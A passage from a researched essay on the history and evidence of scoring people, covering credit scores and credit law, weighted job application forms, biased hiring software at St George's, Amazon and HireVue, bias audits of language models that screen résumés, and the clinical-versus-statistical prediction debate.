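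Willis's own estimate shows how easy it is to overstate the gain. His bank had been approving 58 of every 100 applicants, of whom 49 repaid and 9 did not. With the cut-off at 170, the card would approve 73, including 24 whom the bank had refused. Willis assumes those 24 would repay as reliably as the others, which gives him 66 good loans and 7 bad ones. But nobody had lent to them, so their repayment rate was unknown. If only half of them repaid, there would be 17 bad loans, nearly twice the bank's original 9.

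Department stores took up scoring in the 1960s, while banks held back. Scoring suited credit cards particularly well because a card loan is too small to justify an expensive check. Fishelson-Holstine reports that by the end of the 1970s, 60% of the largest banks and 70% of finance companies were using scores for at least one kind of credit. *The Influence of Bureau Scores, Customized Scores, and Judgmental Review* dates mainstream use to the 1990s. Both accounts could be right, since a bank might have scored card applicants but left mortgage decisions to loan officers.

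### The laws of 1970 and 1974

Congress began regulating credit files before most banks had started scoring. The Retail Credit Company of Atlanta kept files on millions of Americans, and its investigators collected facts about people's debts and gossip about their drinking, marriages and sex lives. In the late 1960s, its plans to computerize the files alarmed members of Congress. The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 limited who could buy a report, gave people the right to learn what was in their file and dispute it, and required bureaus to remove most negative information after seven years. Retail Credit changed its name to Equifax in 1975 and is now one of the three national bureaus, with Experian and TransUnion.

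The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 came out of complaints by women. Lenders often refused married women credit in their own names and ignored some or all of a wife's earnings when a couple applied for a mortgage. The Act banned discrimination by sex and marital status. In 1976 Congress added race, colour, religion, national origin, age and income from public assistance, and gave refused applicants the right to be told why. Lenders could no longer give points for race, as some had in the 1930s, or for being a woman, even though Durand's data suggested that women were better credit risks than men.

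Scoring spread quickly after the Act, Rona-Tas writes, even though an industry representative had objected during the 1974 hearings that formal rules would "freeze credit granting criteria into established molds" and take away lenders' freedom to choose. A lender accused of discrimination could point to a scorecard that treated identical applications identically, but such a scorecard could still have a disparate impact.

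The Federal Reserve's Regulation B, which put the Act into effect, set a standard for scoring systems. To meet it, a system had to be "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound", meaning that the lender had to build it from real data on applicants, use accepted statistical methods and check regularly that it still worked. As the trade site BankersOnline explains, the standard matters only if the system counts age, and a lender can treat a system that doesn't count age as ordinary judgement. A system that meets the standard may use age, provided that it doesn't count being 62 or over against anyone. Willis misread the rule as requiring every commercial lender to have a system that met the standard.

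### One score for every lender

A scorecard like Willis's was specific to one lender, using its application form and data on its past customers. Marketplace's *The history of credit score algorithms* points out that a bank's model would not work for a department store with different customers. A bureau score uses only the credit file, which combines reports from many lenders, so a bank can score someone it has never dealt with. The file also contains the payment record that Durand lacked.

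Management Decision Systems brought out the first widely sold bureau score in 1987, mainly to predict bankruptcy. Fair Isaac followed in 1989 with a general-purpose score that soon became known as FICO, a name the company later adopted. The usual version runs from 300 to 850, with higher scores for lower risk. FICO says that payment history makes up about 35% of the score and the amount a person owes about 30%. Like a COMPAS rank, a FICO score does not correspond to a fixed probability, so people with a score of 680 may default more often at one lender than at another.

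Regulators also gave lenders a reason to prefer bureau scores. Bhide (2017) describes a guide under which federal bank examiners need not ask for further information when a lender uses a generic score. Examiners are likely to ask more about a custom model, because facts like wealth and education may help to predict default but also correlate with race, sex or age.

The biggest change came in 1995, when Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac recommended FICO scores for mortgages. These two federally chartered companies buy mortgages from lenders, so lenders who hoped to sell their loans had good reason to comply. By 2004 Fair Isaac estimated that more than 75% of new American mortgages involved its score. But Freddie Mac did not want lenders to rely on the score alone. The San Francisco Fed's *Credit Scoring Overview* includes Freddie Mac's advice against using scores to screen people out before fully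 reviewing their finances.

Insurers also began using credit files in the 1990s to price car and home policies, with scores designed to predict claims instead of missed payments. Landlords buy tenant-screening scores that may combine credit data with eviction records. Employers can check an applicant's credit report, with permission, but the bureaus don't give them a score. A missed card payment can therefore affect where someone lives and works, although evidence that it predicts default doesn't establish that it predicts how well a person does a job.

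### Wrong files and missing files

The Federal Trade Commission's 2012 study is the best-known attempt to count errors in these files. Its researchers helped 1,001 people review nearly 3,000 of their reports from the three bureaus. About 26% found at least one mistake that could matter to a lender, and 21% disputed something and got a bureau to change it. Scores changed for 13% of people, and 5% moved into a better risk category, which could mean a cheaper loan. For about one person in 250, the score changed by more than 100 points.

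So most errors did little harm, and people who quote 26% as the share of consumers paying too much are exaggerating. But the Federal Reserve Board estimated that about 225 million people had files, and 5% of that is around 11 million. The Board also observed that a loan officer reading a report has a chance to notice a mistake, and that automatic scoring removes this chance.

Others have no score at all. In 2015 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, estimated that 26 million American adults had no credit file in 2010 and another 19 million had one too thin or too old to score. Ten years later it corrected its method, which roughly halved its 2010 estimate of adults without a file, and put the number for 2020 at about 7 million. People who are young, have recently immigrated or have always paid cash still have trouble getting a good score, because the usual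 way to get one is to have already borrowed.

### The Apple Card complaints

In November 2019 the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that Apple's new credit card had given him a credit limit twenty times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns and she had the better credit score. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak said his limit was ten times his wife's. Customer service staff could not explain the difference, and many people concluded that the algorithm was sexist.

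New York's Department of Financial Services examined data on nearly 400,000 applicants from the state and reported in March 2021 that Goldman Sachs, the bank behind the card, had not unlawfully discriminated against women. Men and women with similar credit records had received similar results. But the department criticised the bank for poor customer service and a lack of transparency.

The people who complained had assumed that couples who share their money should get the same limit. Goldman assessed each person separately, and spouses can have very different files if one of them is the main holder of the cards and the mortgage. The finding is good evidence that the bank did not treat women's files worse than men's, but it leaves open whether the files fairly measured what each spouse could repay. A wife with a thin file and full access to the family's money was probably a better risk than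 her file suggested.

### Machine learning and bank transactions

Newer lenders have tried to compensate for thin credit files by collecting more data about applicants. *Who's Keeping Score* (Hiller and Jones, 2022) lists social media activity, college grades and even the time of day when someone applies. The online lender Upstart applies machine learning to a large set of variables, and it reported that in 2024 more than 90% of its loans went through with no human involvement.

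The mortgage market has moved more slowly. In July 2025 the agency that oversees Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac announced that lenders could use VantageScore 4.0, which competes with FICO and is owned by the three credit bureaus. It can score many people whose credit files have too little information, or none recent enough, for a FICO score, and it counts rent payments if they appear in the file.

Cash-flow models may be the more important change. With the applicant's permission, the lender looks at bank transactions to see how regularly money comes in, how much is left at the end of the month and how often the account is overdrawn. In 1941 Durand guessed that having a steady income and living within it mattered more than the size of the income, but he could find out only whether a borrower had a bank account. In November 2025 FICO and Plaid, a company that connects apps to bank accounts, announced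 a score, planned for release in 2026, that combines cash-flow data with the usual credit file.

In 2019, FinRegLab, a non-profit research group, tested data from six lenders and found that cash-flow measures generally predicted repayment about as well as traditional credit scores, and that combining the two often worked better still. This is encouraging for people without a credit history who have a bank account and are willing to let a lender see its records. As in Durand's study, though, selective labels make the results less certain for applicants the lenders had been refusing.

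## Scoring job applicants: from weighted application forms to résumé software

Employers were scoring job applicants before Burgess scored parolees. In 1915 the American Tobacco Company hired the psychologist Walter Dill Scott to help it choose salesmen. *Walter Dill Scott* (Lynch, 1968) describes how Scott had six managers interview and rank the same 36 applicants. The company planned to hire about half of the men, but the managers disagreed on whether 28 of them belonged in the top 18 or the bottom 18.

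Scott decided that interviews were unscientific and devised an intelligence test to replace them. The managers' disagreement showed that some of them had to be wrong, but a test could be wrong too. Scott checked his tests at the Cheney Brothers silk company by giving them to production workers whom their superiors had already rated as very efficient, middling or unfit. During the First World War, the US Army used a system he had built to classify and assign about three million men, and afterwards he went back to advising businesses.

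### Points for a salesman's answers

A weighted application form gives each answer points according to how past good and poor workers answered the same question. In *Procedures in employment psychology*, Bingham and Freyd (1926) explain how to make one. The investigator agrees with the firm on a measure of success, finds workers whose success is already known, and looks for questions that the good and poor workers answer differently.

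One of their examples asks salesmen, "Can you do good work while people are looking on?"

| | Yes | No | Total | Share answering yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful salesmen | 32 | 8 | 40 | 80% |
| Unsuccessful salesmen | 23 | 23 | 46 | 50% |

Bingham and Freyd test whether chance could explain the gap of 30 percentage points by comparing it with its standard error, a measure of how much such a gap tends to vary by luck. The standard error here is √(0.8 × 0.2/40 + 0.5 × 0.5/46), or about 10 points. They keep a question if the gap is at least twice its standard error, and this gap is about three times its standard error. An applicant therefore gets +1 for "yes" and −1 for "no". The investigator scores every other question that passes in the same way and adds up the results.

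Burgess soon used nearly the same arithmetic on parolees. Bingham and Freyd also described a version that gave more points to more predictive answers, but they thought it was rarely worth the extra work.

A single question is a weak predictor of success. Of the 55 men who said yes, 58% were successful, compared with 26% of the 31 who said no, so a firm that hired only the first group would turn away eight successful salesmen. Applicants also have a reason to say yes whether or not it's true. Bingham and Freyd advised arranging questions so that applicants could not easily guess which answers would raise their scores.

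Their manual also shows how a minimum score could reduce hiring mistakes. One factory had trained 337 men as inspectors, of whom 224 had proved satisfactory. Among the 281 who scored at least 70 on the Army's intelligence test, 75% were satisfactory, compared with 23% of the 56 who scored lower. Rejecting those 56 would have kept out about 43 poor inspectors and 13 good ones, cutting the number of mistakes from 113 to about 83. This 27% reduction is larger than the 15% possible with Burgess's table, but it would probably be smaller for new recruits if the factory had chosen the cut-off using these same men's results. Some firms also set a maximum score, because clever people soon left dull jobs.

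According to *Procedures in employment psychology*, most firms at the time relied on general impressions or on "pseudoscientific" methods of reading character. A form checked against how well real workers did was an improvement, but the check was only as good as the measure of success. Bingham and Freyd warned that foremen's ratings of their men were usually unreliable.

The check did not keep out questions about ancestry either. Their model application form, for life insurance salesmen, includes the item "Lineage or birth", with suggested answers such as American, Irish and Hebrew. The personal-history questions in *Procedures in employment psychology* include where the worker was born, which country his parents came from, what his father did and which parent he preferred. An investigator was supposed to keep only the questions that predicted success. But if customers or managers favoured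 men of a certain descent, descent would predict success, and the method would award points for it.

### Predicting who would stay

After the Second World War, many weighted application forms were used to predict how long an employee would stay. Justice (1970), in *Development of a weighted application blank* ("blank" is an old word for a form), made one for a department store where each new salesclerk cost about $100, not counting lost sales. All the clerks he studied were women, and he examined facts including their age, marital status, number of dependent children and the age of the youngest child.

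Justice reviewed earlier company studies, whose lists of useful facts are a strange mixture. In a 1951 study of department store salesclerks, Mosel and Wade tested 42 facts and kept 12, including height and weight. About one useless fact in 20 would pass their test by chance, so around two of the 42 could have passed that way. In 1958, Minor tested 32 facts about clerical workers and kept 11, including their fathers' occupations.

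The better studies tested the finished score on people they had not used to build it, which Burgess had not done. In Minor's check group, half of all the women had stayed for three and a half years or more, compared with 74% of those his score selected. In a small check on 30 new car workers, another form would have rejected 72% of those who left early and 28% of those who stayed.

These results make the forms look somewhat more useful than they would have been in actual hiring. Justice, for example, compared women who stayed at least a year with those who quit within six months. He left out everyone in between and anyone the store had dismissed for cause, so his two groups were easier to tell apart than ordinary applicants. Tenure is also only a proxy for job performance, since a clerk may stay for years and sell little, and a good one may leave because the store treats her badly.

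By then many of the questions had become legally risky. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned employment discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex and national origin. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* in 1971, the Supreme Court extended the ban to disparate impact. Many employers dropped their tests instead of paying for the research needed to defend them.

### St George's copies its selectors

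In the late 1970s Geoffrey Franglen, a member of staff at St George's Hospital Medical School in London, wrote a program that scored applicants by imitating the school's selectors rather than by predicting who would succeed. He wanted to reduce the work of choosing applicants to interview and make the choices more consistent, and he based the program on a study of how the selectors graded application forms. *A Blot on the Profession* (1988), an editorial in the British Medical Journal, reports that by 1979 the program's results had a 90–95% correlation with the selectors' gradings. By 1982 the computer was doing all the initial selection.

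The selectors had been marking down women and people from ethnic minorities, so the program did too. The application form had no question about race, but the program inferred it from the applicant's surname and place of birth. As many as 60 of the roughly 2,000 applicants each year may have been denied an interview purely because of their sex or racial origin.

Joe Collier, a senior lecturer at the school, found this out by accident in November 1986. Collier (2020), in *a racist episode a necessary reminder*, recalls walking past an office where an administrator, William Evans, was using the program. He asked Evans to enter an applicant as a white man, and the score was 19, low enough for an interview. When Evans changed the applicant to a non-white woman, the score rose to 37, which meant rejection. Franglen then came in, and when Collier told him the program was illegal, he replied, "It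 used to be worse."

Evans had raised the problem in 1984, and his manager had told him to keep it confidential. According to Collier, a senior committee had also reviewed the program before the school adopted it and had seen nothing wrong. Collier and a colleague, Aggrey Burke, reported the program to the Commission for Racial Equality, which enforced the race relations law. In 1988 the commission's inquiry found the school guilty of discrimination. The school cooperated and offered places to three people it had previously turned down.

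The editorial stresses that the program only reflected existing bias and introduced none of its own. That is fair, but it understates the danger. Once the school relied on the program for the whole first stage, an applicant had no chance of being assessed at that stage by a selector less prejudiced than the rest. The high correlation also made the program look accurate, but it measured only how well the program copied people whose judgement nobody had tested.

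St George's had a better record than most London medical schools. About 12% of its students had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster. No one can judge whether a school is fair from such figures without also knowing who applied, so the commission recommended adding a question about racial origin to the national application form. Checking a score for racial bias usually requires data on race, which the score itself should not use.

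### Online applications and Amazon's experiment

Commercial hiring software spread from the 1990s. *Responsible Data Management* (Stoyanovich, Howe and Jagadish, 2020) describes tools that find candidates, let people apply with one click, screen applicants and help with interviews. Easier applications mean more of them, so employers have a greater need for a way to narrow them down. The paper cites Bogen and Rieke's finding that these tools rarely decide to hire anyone but often reject people automatically.

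A keyword filter is the simplest way to screen résumés with software. The employer lists words that a suitable résumé should contain, and the software discards or ranks lower the résumés that lack them. Unlike the compiler of a weighted application form, the employer doesn't have to check whether workers with those words on their résumés did the job better. The filter may reject a good nurse because she wrote "RN" instead of "registered nurse".

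Amazon tried instead to learn from data which words to look for in a résumé. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters report, draws on interviews with five people familiar with the project. Beginning in 2014, a team in Edinburgh that grew to about a dozen people built 500 models for different jobs and locations. The models learned to recognise some 50,000 terms from résumés sent to the company over ten years. The tool rated candidates from one to five stars.

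Most of those résumés came from men. By 2015 the team had realised that the tool was marking down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and those of graduates of two women's colleges. It gave little weight to programming skills that most applicants shared, and more to verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured".

Amazon edited the models to treat the known terms neutrally, but nobody could be sure that the models did not rely on other signs of sex. St George's program had used sex explicitly, so anyone reading its code could have found it. Among 50,000 terms, the same information can be spread across many ordinary words, where it is harder to find.

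According to Dastin, Amazon's tool not only marked women down but also recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, and its results were almost random. Retellings often leave out these other failures. Amazon had disbanded the team by early 2017. It told Reuters that its recruiters had never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but it did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations. There are no public figures for how much the tool marked women down or how many people it affected.

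### HireVue and facial analysis

HireVue scored interviews as well as paperwork. Applicants answered recorded questions by webcam, and the software analysed their words, voices and facial expressions. Wired's *Job Screening Service Halts Facial Analysis of Applicants* (2021) reports that it rated their suitability for the job and traits such as "dependability" and "emotional intelligence". About 700 companies, including Unilever and Delta, used HireVue's technology. It helped screen more than 6 million videos in 2020, though for some it only transcribed the answers.

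In 2019 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, complained to the Federal Trade Commission that the tools were unproven, invasive and prone to bias (EPIC, 2021). The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett told Wired that a face does not on its own reveal emotion or character. Stoyanovich and colleagues called software that judges people by body language and speech patterns "at best an elaborate random number generator".

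In January 2021 HireVue announced that it had dropped facial analysis. SHRM's *HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening* dates the change to March 2020. HireVue (2021) explained that its software had improved so much at analysing language that the images no longer added much. Its chief executive, Kevin Parker, gave Wired a slightly different reason, saying that facial analysis added some value but "wasn't worth the concern".

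Both reasons may be true, and neither is evidence that employers needed to score faces. But dropping the images did not show that the rest of the score predicted job performance. HireVue also released an outside audit, which concluded that its assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". The auditors examined one assessment, for people early in their careers, as a representative case. HireVue's chief data scientist said that the company checked for bias by sex, race and age, but acknowledged that it was harder to know whether something like a stutter could affect a score.

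### Language models that read résumés

A large language model, the kind of software behind AI chatbots, can assess a résumé against a job advertisement without any records of the employer's own workers. This makes it much easier to set up than Amazon's tool. It also lets an employer skip the central step of the 1926 method, checking the answers against people who had done the job well or badly.

Good figures on the number of job applications now screened by software are hard to find. Gao, Jiang and Yan write in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) that virtually all Fortune 500 companies use screening software from Workday, the defendant in the discrimination case *Mobley v. Workday*. That figure counts customers and doesn't show how often the software's score decides who gets rejected.

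Gao and colleagues also ran one of the largest tests of bias in language models. They adapted a method economists use to test human employers, in which researchers send made-up applications that are identical except for a name typical of Black or White Americans. In the field experiment they followed, researchers sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large American firms, and the callback rate was 1.6 percentage points higher for White names than for Black names.

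To test the models, the researchers took about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs and wrote four pairs of candidates for each. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex. Each model was given one candidate at a time and answered yes or no to whether that person should get a phone interview. Fourteen models each evaluated 24,024 pairs, and thirteen of them also evaluated 48,048 pairs of men and women.

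| Model | White rate minus Black rate (percentage points) | Male rate minus female rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 | +0.11 |

GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured White names slightly more than the human employers had. It chose only the White candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black candidate in 443, and treated both alike in the other 94%. None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured White names, and nine favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points (Llama-3.1-8B). Most also favoured women, by up to 5.8 points (Claude 3 Haiku). GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, had no significant gap by race or sex.

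Gao and colleagues suggest that companies' efforts to train bias out of their models first overshot and then came closer to neutral. This is plausible, but the panel has only one model from 2023, and the results for later models don't consistently follow release order. Llama-3.3-70B came out four months after Llama-3.1-8B, from the same company, and had almost no racial gap. The safer conclusion is that the direction and size of the bias depend on the model. A 3-point gap also matters more in software than in one manager's decisions, since an employer that screens 10,000 Black and 10,000 White applicants would give one group about 300 more interviews.

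Other audits have found the older kind of bias. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) cites two 2024 audits, one by Wilson and Caliskan and one by An and colleagues, in which names affected the results. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested six models that anyone can download and varied the wording of the job advertisement. "Agentic" language, which stresses qualities like assertiveness, lowered the models' scores for women. "Communal" language, which stresses qualities like cooperation, partly reversed this. Coded language that hinted at excluding people lowered the scores of non-White candidates, and by a larger amount.

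These findings are less contradictory than they look. Gao and colleagues signalled race and sex through names, whereas the models in *Linguistic Triggers* received an explicit label, and an experiment that removed the label showed that it was the main cause of the gaps. Real résumés rarely state a person's race, so the test with names is closer to ordinary hiring. But Gao and colleagues used the same short instructions throughout, so their test could not detect the effect of a badly worded advertisement. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) argues that the design of such tests can affect the results as much as demographic bias does.

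An employer can't learn much about its own screening from a published audit, even one of the same model. It would have to test the version, instructions and advertisements it uses, and repeat the test when any of them changes. New York City has required bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023, but a model could treat every group alike and still choose people who are bad at the job. An employer can find that out only by tracking how its hires perform or by running a field trial.

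*Monocultural Biases* (2026) raises the concern that different models may share the same biases, so that an applicant who fails one employer's screening also fails the next one's. One employer's audit could miss this problem. In the paper's experiment, each model answered 121,600 queries asking it to choose between two candidates, with varying signals of race, sex or age. Scott's six managers were unreliable judges, but they disagreed so often that a man one of them rejected still had a good chance with another.

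## The case for scores over unaided human judgement

The case for scores starts from results like Walter Dill Scott's, in which six managers could not agree on which half of 36 applicants to hire. Supporters only have to show that scores are better than expert opinion, the usual alternative, at predicting what people will do, even if they aren't good at it.

### Meehl's question

In his 1954 book, *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Paul Meehl turned this into a testable question by asking whether experts or fixed rules predict more accurately. An expert thinks over the facts about a person and reaches a prediction informally, while a rule combines the facts according to how often the outcome happened in past cases. Recht spells out Meehl's conditions for the comparison. There must be only a few possible outcomes, such as keeping or violating parole, the expert and the rule must have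 the same facts, and accuracy must be averaged over many cases.

Meehl answered that the rule would never do worse. He still considered experts indispensable for open-ended questions, and he didn't mind if they supplied the facts the rule used. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) describes a 1941 study of electroshock therapy for schizophrenia. Its scale combined 30 ratings of each patient, including psychiatrists' impressions of whether he had an "anal" or an "oral" character. Across 343 patients, the scale correctly predicted which of five outcomes a patient would have about 81% of the time, compared with about 45% for the psychiatric staff.

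The earliest study in Meehl's book was Burgess's. Two prison psychiatrists sorted men who came before the Illinois parole board into likely violators, unlikely violators and uncertain cases. Burgess's tally of favourable factors predicted success for anyone with at least ten and violation for everyone else.

| | Right when predicting success | Right when predicting violation |
|---|---|---|
| First psychiatrist | 85% | 30% |
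| Second psychiatrist | 80% | 51% |
| Burgess's tally | 86% | 51% |

These are Recht's figures. Grove and Meehl give 3,000 men and three psychiatrists, but the tally's two percentages match those calculated from Burgess's table of 1,000 Joliet men. About 28% of those men violated parole, so the first psychiatrist could have picked likely violators nearly as well at random.

The comparison was not quite fair to either side. The psychiatrists could skip hard cases, while the tally covered every man. But Burgess had built the tally from these same men's outcomes, so it would probably have done a little worse on new prisoners. Grove and Meehl dismiss this problem because they mistakenly believed that experts had decided in advance which factors were favourable.

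### What the reviews found

Meehl had about 20 such studies in 1954. Grove and colleagues later collected 136, on subjects including parole violation, success at work, medical diagnosis and business failure. They counted one method as better only if the gap was at least about as large as that between 60% and 50% correct. By that standard, the rule was better in 64 studies, the expert was better in 8, and the two were roughly even in the other 64. The eight exceptions had nothing obvious in common, so they did not reveal a type of prediction better left to experts. The experts' experience and professional training made little difference.

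If anything, the comparisons in the review gave the experts an advantage, because in most of the studies they had all the information the formula used and more, and they never had less. In one study, college counsellors predicted new students' grades using test scores, school records, personality inventories and an interview. A formula based on one aptitude test and the student's high-school record predicted women's grades about as well as the counsellors did, and men's grades better.

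A 2006 review by Ægisdóttir and colleagues compared statistical methods with expert judgement on 48 predictions. According to Recht, the statistical method did better on 52% of them, about as well on 38% and worse on 10%. The newest direct evidence on reoffending comes from Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues (2025), who combined 31 studies with 45,673 judgements of risk in *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments*. The tools predicted violent, sexual and general offending better than unstructured judgement did, and still did so after the researchers allowed for weaknesses in the studies.

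The results from medicine are less one-sided. *Clinical judgment shows similar and sometimes superior discrimination* (Colunga-Lozano, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 41 studies that compared clinicians' forecasts with those of statistical models. In 124 comparisons of how well each ranked patients by risk, the model did better in 31, the clinician did better in 35, and 58 showed no significant difference. In the typical study, given one patient who went on to have the outcome and one who did not, a model would rate the first as riskier about 73% of the time, compared with 71% for a clinician. The models' probabilities were more accurate than the clinicians' in the four studies that compared them.

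Nearly all of those studies had a high risk of bias, but their results are still hard to reconcile with Meehl's "never". A doctor at the bedside may have information that the model lacks, and Meehl's claim applied only when both had the same facts. In the older studies, though, extra facts rarely helped the experts.

Structured professional judgement is a compromise between a score and an unaided opinion. An evaluator rates a list of researched risk factors and then decides how risky the person is, without adding up points. Palo Alto University's *What Do Recent Meta-Analyses Reveal About the Comparison of Structured Professional Judgment* concludes that this method predicts violence about as well as a score. A parole board could therefore improve on intuition without using a formula to make the decision.

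Beating an expert is also a low standard. Palo Alto University cites a review of 73 samples in which, on average, only 41% of people the tools classed as high risk for violence went on to commit a violent offence. Another review found that studies by a tool's own designers reported results about twice as good as those by independent researchers.

### Why averages favour the rule

Recht argues that Meehl's result is unsurprising, because judging predictions by their average accuracy almost guarantees it. Suppose 100 prisoners have identical records and 30 of them would reoffend. Someone who predicts "no" for all of them is right 70 times. An expert who knows that 30 will reoffend, but not which ones, might instead predict "yes" for 30 prisoners at random. The expert would be right only 58 times on average (9 times with "yes" and 49 with "no"), because each "yes" has a 30% chance of being right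 and each "no" has a 70% chance.

Other ways of scoring lead to the same conclusion. If missing a reoffender is three times as bad as wrongly flagging someone, the best choice is to say "yes" for all 100 men, which gives a penalty of 70 points, compared with 90 for saying "no" for all of them. If the forecaster has to give probabilities, and the penalty is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for reoffending, 0 for not), the best forecast is 30% for every man.

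Let q be the share of people with a given record who have the outcome, and let S(p, 1) and S(p, 0) be the penalties for predicting p when the outcome does and does not occur. The average penalty for that group is q × S(p, 1) + (1 − q) × S(p, 0). The best p therefore depends only on S and q, and statistical methods can estimate q. The population's average penalty is a weighted average of these group penalties, so the best strategy is to use the best prediction for each group.

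This describes the best rule in hindsight. A real rule has to use past rates, which may come from too few cases or be out of date. Grove and Meehl play down this problem because an expert's experience goes out of date too, whereas Recht thinks it is the most worrying one in practice. The history of parole supports Recht, since both the Illinois tables and Sanders's federal one did worse on later prisoners. However, neither case shows that an expert would have done better.

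Inconsistency is a large part of why experts fail to match the rates they have seen. In 1970 the psychologist Lewis Goldberg used 29 clinicians' ratings of personality-test profiles to work out a formula that imitated each clinician. Every formula diagnosed patients more accurately than the clinician it copied, because it applied that person's own weights in the same way every time. The program at St George's also copied its selectors, but its consistency did not remove their prejudice.

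### The broken leg

People with the same record can differ in ways that the record leaves out but an expert may notice. Meehl's own example is a professor who, according to a formula, has an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday. Anyone who learns that he has just broken his leg and is in a hip cast should ignore the formula.

Grove and Meehl reply that when the expert and the formula agree, they are right equally often. With a yes-or-no outcome, the expert can therefore do better overall only by being right more than half the time when overruling the formula. Since the studies show that experts don't do better overall, they can't be right more often than wrong when they overrule it. Experts tend to remember the mistakes they prevented and overlook the ones they introduced.

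A hip cast is also an unusually good reason for an exception, because anyone can see it and everyone knows it keeps people from going to the cinema. A parole board that overrules a score because a prisoner seems remorseful can't be sure that he is remorseful or that remorse will keep him from reoffending.

But Grove and Meehl admit that overall results could hide some cases where experts are right to overrule the formula. Many disagreements with the formula may come from experts weighing ordinary facts inconsistently, and these errors could outweigh a smaller number of well-founded exceptions. If so, telling experts never to overrule it would lose their best contribution. Grove and Meehl suggest that experts do so only occasionally and for very clear reasons, though in 1996 they knew of no study that had tested the idea.

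In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied bail judges who could overrule an algorithm, and found that 90% of the judges performed worse than the algorithm when they overruled it. This strongly supports Grove and Meehl's caution, but it doesn't justify a system without exceptions. Louisiana's bar on parole hearings prevents the board from making an exception even for a fact as decisive as the broken leg in Meehl's example.

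Some critics object to applying group rates to individuals. The psychologist Gordon Allport argued in 1942 that if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it doesn't follow that a particular one has an 80% chance of doing so. In Allport's view, he is certain either to reoffend or not to, and someone who knew all the causes in his life could say which. The epidemiologist Bradford Hill answered the same kind of objection in medicine by pointing out that if every patient is unique, a doctor can't learn anything from earlier patients either. Grove and Meehl argue that odds matter even for a single event, because someone forced to play Russian roulette once would still choose a revolver holding one bullet over one holding five.

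### The New York bail simulation

Judges seem inconsistent in much the same way as Goldberg's clinicians. *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers* (Ludwig and Mullainathan, 2021) cites a study in which Louisiana judges gave sentences about 6% longer after unexpected defeats for Louisiana State University's football team. In New York City, the most lenient fifth of judges released defendants before trial at a rate nearly 25 percentage points higher than the strictest fifth.

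Selective labels make it difficult to test whether a score would do better. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, published in 2018 by the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, offered a partial solution. They used records of about 758,000 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Their model predicted who would fail to appear in court, the only risk that judges were supposed to consider under state law.

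The solution works because the courts assigned cases to judges more or less at random. Suppose a lenient judge releases 85 of every 100 defendants and a stricter judge releases 75. Both see similar people, and the researchers know what happened to all 85 whom the lenient judge released. They can let the model pick the ten riskiest of the 85 to jail, which leaves 75. If fewer of these people miss court than of the strict judge's 75, the model has chosen better than the strict judge, as it did in New York.

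This test can show only the effect of using the model to jail more people than the lenient judges did. To estimate the effect of using it for every decision, the researchers had to assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with similar records. On that assumption, using the model could have reduced failures to appear by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing failures to appear. Judges had released nearly half of the defendants whom the model placed in the riskiest 1%, and more than half of those released failed to appear.

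The second projection, the cut in jailing, depends especially on the assumption, because it requires releasing people whom judges had jailed. A judge may have jailed someone for a good reason that isn't in the data, such as a threat made in the courtroom. The simulation also can't show how judges would respond to the model's advice, since it assumes the model makes the decision. Ludwig and Mullainathan concede that algorithms in criminal justice have often helped less in practice than people expected.

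### From accuracy to policy

Grove and Meehl draw the most sweeping conclusion from this evidence, that it is "unethical" to use the less accurate method when someone's freedom or career is at stake. When the two methods are equally accurate, they prefer the formula because it usually costs less. Meehl estimated that deciding about a patient in a case conference at a veterans' hospital cost at least 12 times as much as having a supervised clerk apply a formula.

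Recht accepts Meehl's result but doesn't want statistical rules to make the final decision. An institution may care about its average result, while the person it is judging cares about their own case, and a doctor or judge may consider benefits that nobody has put into the data. Recht also warns that experts who spend their time following rules can become complacent and lose their skills. A comparison of accuracy won't capture this decline if the experts in it learned their jobs before the score was introduced.

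Another argument for scores, made by Ludwig and Mullainathan, is that their faults are easier to diagnose and fix than those of human psychology. For example, changing one applicant's race and sex was enough to expose the bias in the St George's program. Nobody could have run the same test on a human selector, who would have remembered the first application and could have given an innocent reason for any difference.

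But Joe Collier could run that test only because he found the program by chance, and a defendant can't run one on COMPAS because its weights are secret. Ludwig and Mullainathan therefore say that scores are easier to fix "when regulated well". They blame many failures on shoddy construction, and complain that existing regulations give the people who build and buy algorithms too little reason to do better. They favour using scores and want stronger oversight of them.

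Others worry that heavy regulation would protect a worse status quo. Grove and Meehl made a similar point about clinicians who thought it unethical to use another clinic's formula before testing it on their own patients. They found this scruple strange in people who had never tested their own judgement. A law can create the same double standard if it requires expensive proof that a score works but no proof that the official who would otherwise decide is reliable. Agencies that can't afford the proof will go back to relying on that official, even if their judgement is poor.

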